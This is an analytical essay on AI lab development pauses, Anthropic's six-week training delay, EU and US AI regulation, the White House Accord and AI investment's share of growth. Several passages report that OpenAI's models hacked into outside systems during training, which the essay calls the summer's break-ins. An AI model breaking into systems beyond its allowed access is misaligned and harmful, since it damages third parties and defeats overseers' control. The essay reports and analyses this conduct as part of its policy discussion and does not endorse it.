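A lab loses the most from a pause when its business is growing fastest, which is also when its models are likely to be improving fastest.

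The cost is probably well below 16%. The calculation assumes all growth comes from the delayed model, but Anthropic can still win customers for the models it already sells. The smaller research projects that continued will make up some of the lost time, as Amodei acknowledges. Pretraining is only one stage of development, and starting it six weeks late delays the release by the full six weeks only if nothing else would have held it up. In the meantime, Anthropic can use the chips to serve customers or improve existing models.

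The 16% would be too low, however, if customers left for a rival during the gap and didn't come back, because the gap would then reduce Anthropic's growth as well as delay it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic could afford even a $4 billion loss. It had more than 30 times that amount in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, shortly before it disclosed the delay. The decision shows that a rich lab can choose to wait. We can infer less from it about OpenAI, which was losing money much faster when it paused, and whose pauses followed incidents.

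### Faster progress despite the delays

METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Tech Trenches, the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. METR found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

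Anthropic's six-week delay may offset only part of one year's acceleration. A lab that works for 46 weeks at double last year's pace makes 92 weeks of progress by last year's standard, even if it makes none in the other six. At the bottom of METR's range, it would still make about 60. The delay is also a small fraction of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

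The 14-day rule addresses the cause more directly because it interrupts the use of new models to build newer ones. But researchers can keep using the previous model, so they lose only the new model's improvement over it. That improvement is small when releases are a month apart and larger if a single model is a big advance.

Employees were still afraid, too. On 24 November Axios reported worries about the safety of unreleased Anthropic and OpenAI models. Lotz describes the broader concern as a widening gap between what models can do and how well people can control them. She also notes a report that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems, a view others dispute. Amodei has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. Someone who expects such a handover to go well has less reason to slow down, regardless of the company's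 revenue.

Google kept releasing models while its rivals held theirs back, even though Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had supported Amodei's first essay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a hostile article. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, ETV Bharat reported, but he also said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. So leaders' opinions about pacing are a poor guide to which companies will delay a product.

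When a lab considers slowing down alone, it fears that rivals will put out releases like Google's. Nobody has published figures on customers who switched during those weeks, so it is unclear whether Google gained from its rivals' caution.

The danger from China may be smaller than lab leaders often suggest. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American labs closely. When US labs hold back releases, Chinese labs have less to learn from, so the gap may not shrink much. Limits on development itself would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Google gets less help from Anthropic's releases than Chinese labs do, so a US lab worried about its nearest competitor can take little comfort from this argument.

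### Whether the leaders gain from a slowdown

Critics suspect a self-interested motive for the essays, because a rule that slows every company keeps the leaders ahead, and large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of scaring people in order to shape regulation for its own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, said of the second essay that such rules let incumbents set the terms and keep newcomers out.

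Critics got a better argument in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. Tech Trenches reports that the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. In his November essay, Amodei calls for much more, including a regulator that can block dangerous models from being trained or released. Anthropic may have changed its mind in those six weeks, or it may ask for less in private than it does in public.

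The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture. According to UA.News, he argues that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, while the debate about AI is taking place in public, before people who are already wary of the industry. The leaked draft weakens that defense somewhat, because it had been circulating privately.

Amodei's proposed law would apply only to labs at or near the frontier, so a small company could ignore it until it caught up. The leaders would bear the costs first, but a challenger would face the same costs with far less money, just as it began to compete with them. Such a law could both make AI safer and protect Anthropic's position, so the benefit to Anthropic doesn't show that its concern about safety is insincere. The Mythos delay is harder to explain as self-protection, because it held back Anthropic but not its rivals.

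## Government growth policy and the delay of AI rules

Amodei and Altman want limits that apply to every lab, which only a government can enforce. A government that counts on AI for growth may refuse to impose them or postpone rules it has already passed, even if the labs' investors are happy to wait.

### Europe's postponed rules

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* says the goal was to make Europe more competitive by reducing the regulatory burden on companies. The Commission wanted to cut administrative burdens by at least 25% for all businesses, and at least 35% for small and medium ones, by 2029. Valdis Dombrovskis, the economy commissioner, said Europe must not "pay the price for failing to keep up",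 in remarks quoted by Mondaq. A trade news report, ICT Business' *EU Delays AI Rules After Strong Pressure from Companies*, says the Commission also wanted to calm a backlash from industry.

The Commission also proposed a delay because the technical standards that support the Act were late. The Act's strictest duties for AI systems apply to "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Regulators will presume that a company meets these duties if it follows the official standards. The Commission proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards, with a maximum delay of 16 months, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that, in the final law, the EU's legislators gave late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities as the reasons for the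 delay.

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

| Rules | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine those makers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
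| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Legislators dropped the link to standards and chose fixed dates. Even if the standards are ready in early 2027, the duties for hiring tools won't apply until December. A lack of standards wouldn't explain those remaining months of delay. But companies can plan around a fixed date, and late standards won't automatically cause another postponement.

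For some products the delay could be permanent. The Act will generally not cover high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes may never have to meet those duties, which gives it a reason to launch before they begin.

Not all critics of the Act think the Omnibus weakened it much. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who believes the EU overregulates AI, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She thinks the EU mainly gave itself more time.

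The Omnibus is good evidence that a wish for growth can delay AI rules, but poor evidence that such a wish speeds up frontier labs. The high-risk duties it delayed concern what people use AI for, and don't determine when OpenAI may train a stronger model or how long Anthropic must test one. The EU kept the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, and these come closer to governing training and testing because they include extra duties for the largest models. The code of practice that treats 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most serious risks belongs to this part of the law.

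The Omnibus also gave the European AI Office, which supervises the largest models, more power over some of the products built on them. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the office can conduct inspections, demand information and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover while a violation continues. Some of the other relief applies only to smaller companies. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the upper limits as 749 employees and either €150 million in annual turnover, roughly what Anthropic now earns in a day, or a slightly smaller balance sheet.

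The delay could still help the labs a little by making it easier for their customers to use AI in hiring or lending. That would increase the labs' revenue but wouldn't directly shorten their safety tests.

### Growth and China in Washington

US officials oppose an AI slowdown because they want economic growth and because they see China as a strategic rival. They often combine these reasons, but each would apply without the other, and they justify different policies. If growth were the only concern, the government should resist any rule whose costs exceed its benefits, but a government worried only about China should be willing to slow down if China reliably did the same.

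The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Almost 94% of the benefit therefore depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity, and no independent estimate supports CCIA's figure.

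Officials used only the strategic argument on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's first essay. President Donald Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" when asked whether the industry should slow down. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, accepted the need for "some guardrails" but said that losing the lead to China would threaten national security. Both remarks appear in ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

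Within days Trump had combined the arguments about growth and competition with China. He wrote on social media that his government would not "hinder or stifle the Growth of this incredible Industry" and that the United States was ahead of China, according to CoinGape's *President Trump Says US Will Not Stifle AI Growth as Industry Expands*. On 29 September he promised never to stifle a technology "bigger than the industrial revolution" and said the country was "leading by a lot", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*. By "growth" he seems to mean the growth of the AI industry as much as of the whole economy. Listeners can't tell from these statements which argument matters more to him.

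Trump appears to want to win the AI race with China, which is a strategic aim but a more ambitious one than not losing. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he hadn't wanted to do anything with China, "because we're leading". If he only feared a Chinese lead, he might have welcomed an agreement that slowed both countries, provided each could check on the other.

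Chip export policy suggests a commercial motive. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A government that cared only about staying ahead of China would be unlikely to approve these sales, unless it thought making Chinese labs depend on American chips was worth the risk. In November the Commerce Department tightened a related rule, making it harder for Chinese developers to get around the limits by renting restricted chips abroad.

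Despite both arguments, the government has held back at least one model, restricting the release of GPT-5.6 in June. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that companies can slow down on their own if they think their models are unsafe. The labs say competition prevents them from slowing down unless the government sets rules, so each side can leave the decision to slow down to the other.

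### The White House Accord

The administration responded to the summer's break-ins with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on 29 September with six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

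In the one-page text, quoted at length in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company promises four layers of control:

1. It will monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training as well as after release, and make sure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team will check that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it too.
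4. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

It is useful that the accord covers training, since the most serious known incidents happened before release. But no court can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". It doesn't set a minimum testing time or limit the pace of development. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, who may want to be hired again.

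The second layer depends on managers listening to their staff. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Haste may have contributed to the break-ins, but the executives could also have ignored the warnings because they didn't believe them.

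The accord didn't reduce any company's safety margin, and it may have increased the margin at companies that had no outside auditor. OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised earlier that month to let in outside evaluators. The more serious objection is that the accord could replace a law. David Sacks, who still advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start". The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the accord's steps into law over time.

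Even without the accord, Congress probably would not have passed a strict law in September. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as divided and thought major legislation unlikely before a serious incident. The accord did, however, give opponents of a strict law something to cite.

### States that regulated anyway

The desire for economic growth has not stopped some US states from regulating AI. California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, yet since January 2026 it has required developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York spends public money on attracting AI research, but its RAISE Act will impose similar requirements from January 2027. Illinois has offered tax breaks for data centres and has also passed a law on independent audits of AI developers.

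These laws mostly give outsiders more information and don't cap the growth of capabilities, so their effect on speed depends on whether disclosure or a bad audit embarrasses a lab into waiting. Connecticut's governor also signed a broad AI law after the CCIA asked him to veto it.

Colorado, by contrast, replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026 with a weaker one based mainly on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements. xAI and the US Justice Department had sued over the original law, but Colorado rewrote it before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). As in Europe, the law mainly concerned high-risk uses, not the training of frontier models.

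The lawsuit was part of a wider federal effort to override, or "preempt", state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. The administration then took other steps, none of them a statute. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

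The main bill in Congress could have done more to delay AI rules. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden some state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Its sponsors introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act, which applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. It would have barred states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of state laws on frontier models. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). At its pace in the first half of 2026, OpenAI would make about 31 flagship releases in three years.

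Since October, politics have moved in the states' favor. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. On 19 November Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, published a new outline under which states could keep any law that protects people more than the federal one. Lau and colleagues cite a report that she also plans disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-sponsor hasn't agreed to the changes. On 22 November the bipartisan National Governors Association asked Congress to preserve states' authority over how people use AI, though it wants the federal government to oversee risks of national and international scope.

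On 5 November, the Justice Department announced a new AI task force that absorbs its previous one. MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* lists coordinating criminal and civil cases among the task force's duties but mentions no new power to cancel state laws. By the start of December, no federal statute had overridden the state laws on frontier models. The new Congress may not be able to pass strict federal rules, because the Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to overcome a presidential veto.

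### How much growth depends on AI investment

A government would have more to lose from restraining AI if its economy relied on AI spending. An estimate by the Harvard economist Jason Furman suggested that the US economy did in the first half of 2025. Using the official GDP accounts, he found that investment in information-processing equipment and software was about 4% of GDP but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. The rest of the economy grew at an annual rate of 0.1%.

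The 92% figure exaggerates the role of AI. The category includes ordinary computers and office software. The calculation also counts imported equipment as investment without subtracting it as an import, although GDP measures only domestic production. And any category's share of growth looks larger when total growth is small. A category that adds one percentage point accounts for two thirds of 1.5% growth, but only one third of 3% growth. Furman also thought that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries grow.

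Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have increased their investment by an average of about $240 billion a year since 2024, to a planned $730 billion in 2026. In an economy of about $30 trillion, a rise of $240 billion is 0.8% of GDP. If GDP grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, the increase directly accounts for about a sixth of that growth, or about a twelfth if half the money goes to imported equipment or to data centres abroad. This rough calculation includes some spending unrelated to AI and leaves out other companies and any productivity gains from using AI.

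Even a twelfth is a lot for four companies, but it is much less than 92%. Depending on this investment for growth is awkward for a government because investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If the four companies spent $730 billion again in 2027, they would employ as many builders and buy as many chips as before, but their direct contribution to growth would be zero. If they cut spending by a third, they would subtract about as much growth as they had been adding each year, before allowing for imports.

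Slowing the labs wouldn't necessarily slow construction, however, because the labs delayed training in 2026 without proposing to stop buying computing power. A government could require longer safety tests and lose little investment in the short run, unless companies expected lower profits and canceled orders. Although Trump often talks about growth, there is no public evidence that US officials rejected a particular safety rule because of its effect on GDP.

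### Whether clear rules help investment

Some supporters of regulation reply that governments don't have to choose between rules and growth, because companies invest more readily when they know what the law will require. Matt Schruers, who heads the industry lobby group CCIA, makes part of the same argument. At the panel Keith covered, he said the goal is a consistent national approach, not overriding state laws for its own sake, and that conflicting state rules cost small businesses most. A strict national law would remove those conflicts as well as a lenient one would. Alan Butler of EPIC told the same panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. But Schruers also wants to avoid unnecessary barriers to developing and adopting AI, and a strict law could create some.

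Public distrust can hold back investment too. Many communities have tried to block data centres, and Trump warned on 29 September that companies might have to build them overseas if the opposition continued. He said the companies had agreed to win people over by supporting local schools or reducing energy costs. Safety rules might also ease the opposition, but many objections concern water, farmland and electricity bills, which a law on frontier models wouldn't address.

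California provides the best evidence so far of how investors respond to AI rules. Its law on frontier models was in force throughout 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, raised more money than any AI companies had before. The law plainly didn't drive investors away, but they might have invested even if they disliked it. Publishing a safety framework, as the law requires, also costs a lab very little. A rule that held back every new model for two or three months, like the one Amodei proposes, would cost the labs far more, so investors' reaction to California's law is weak evidence of how they would respond to such a rule.
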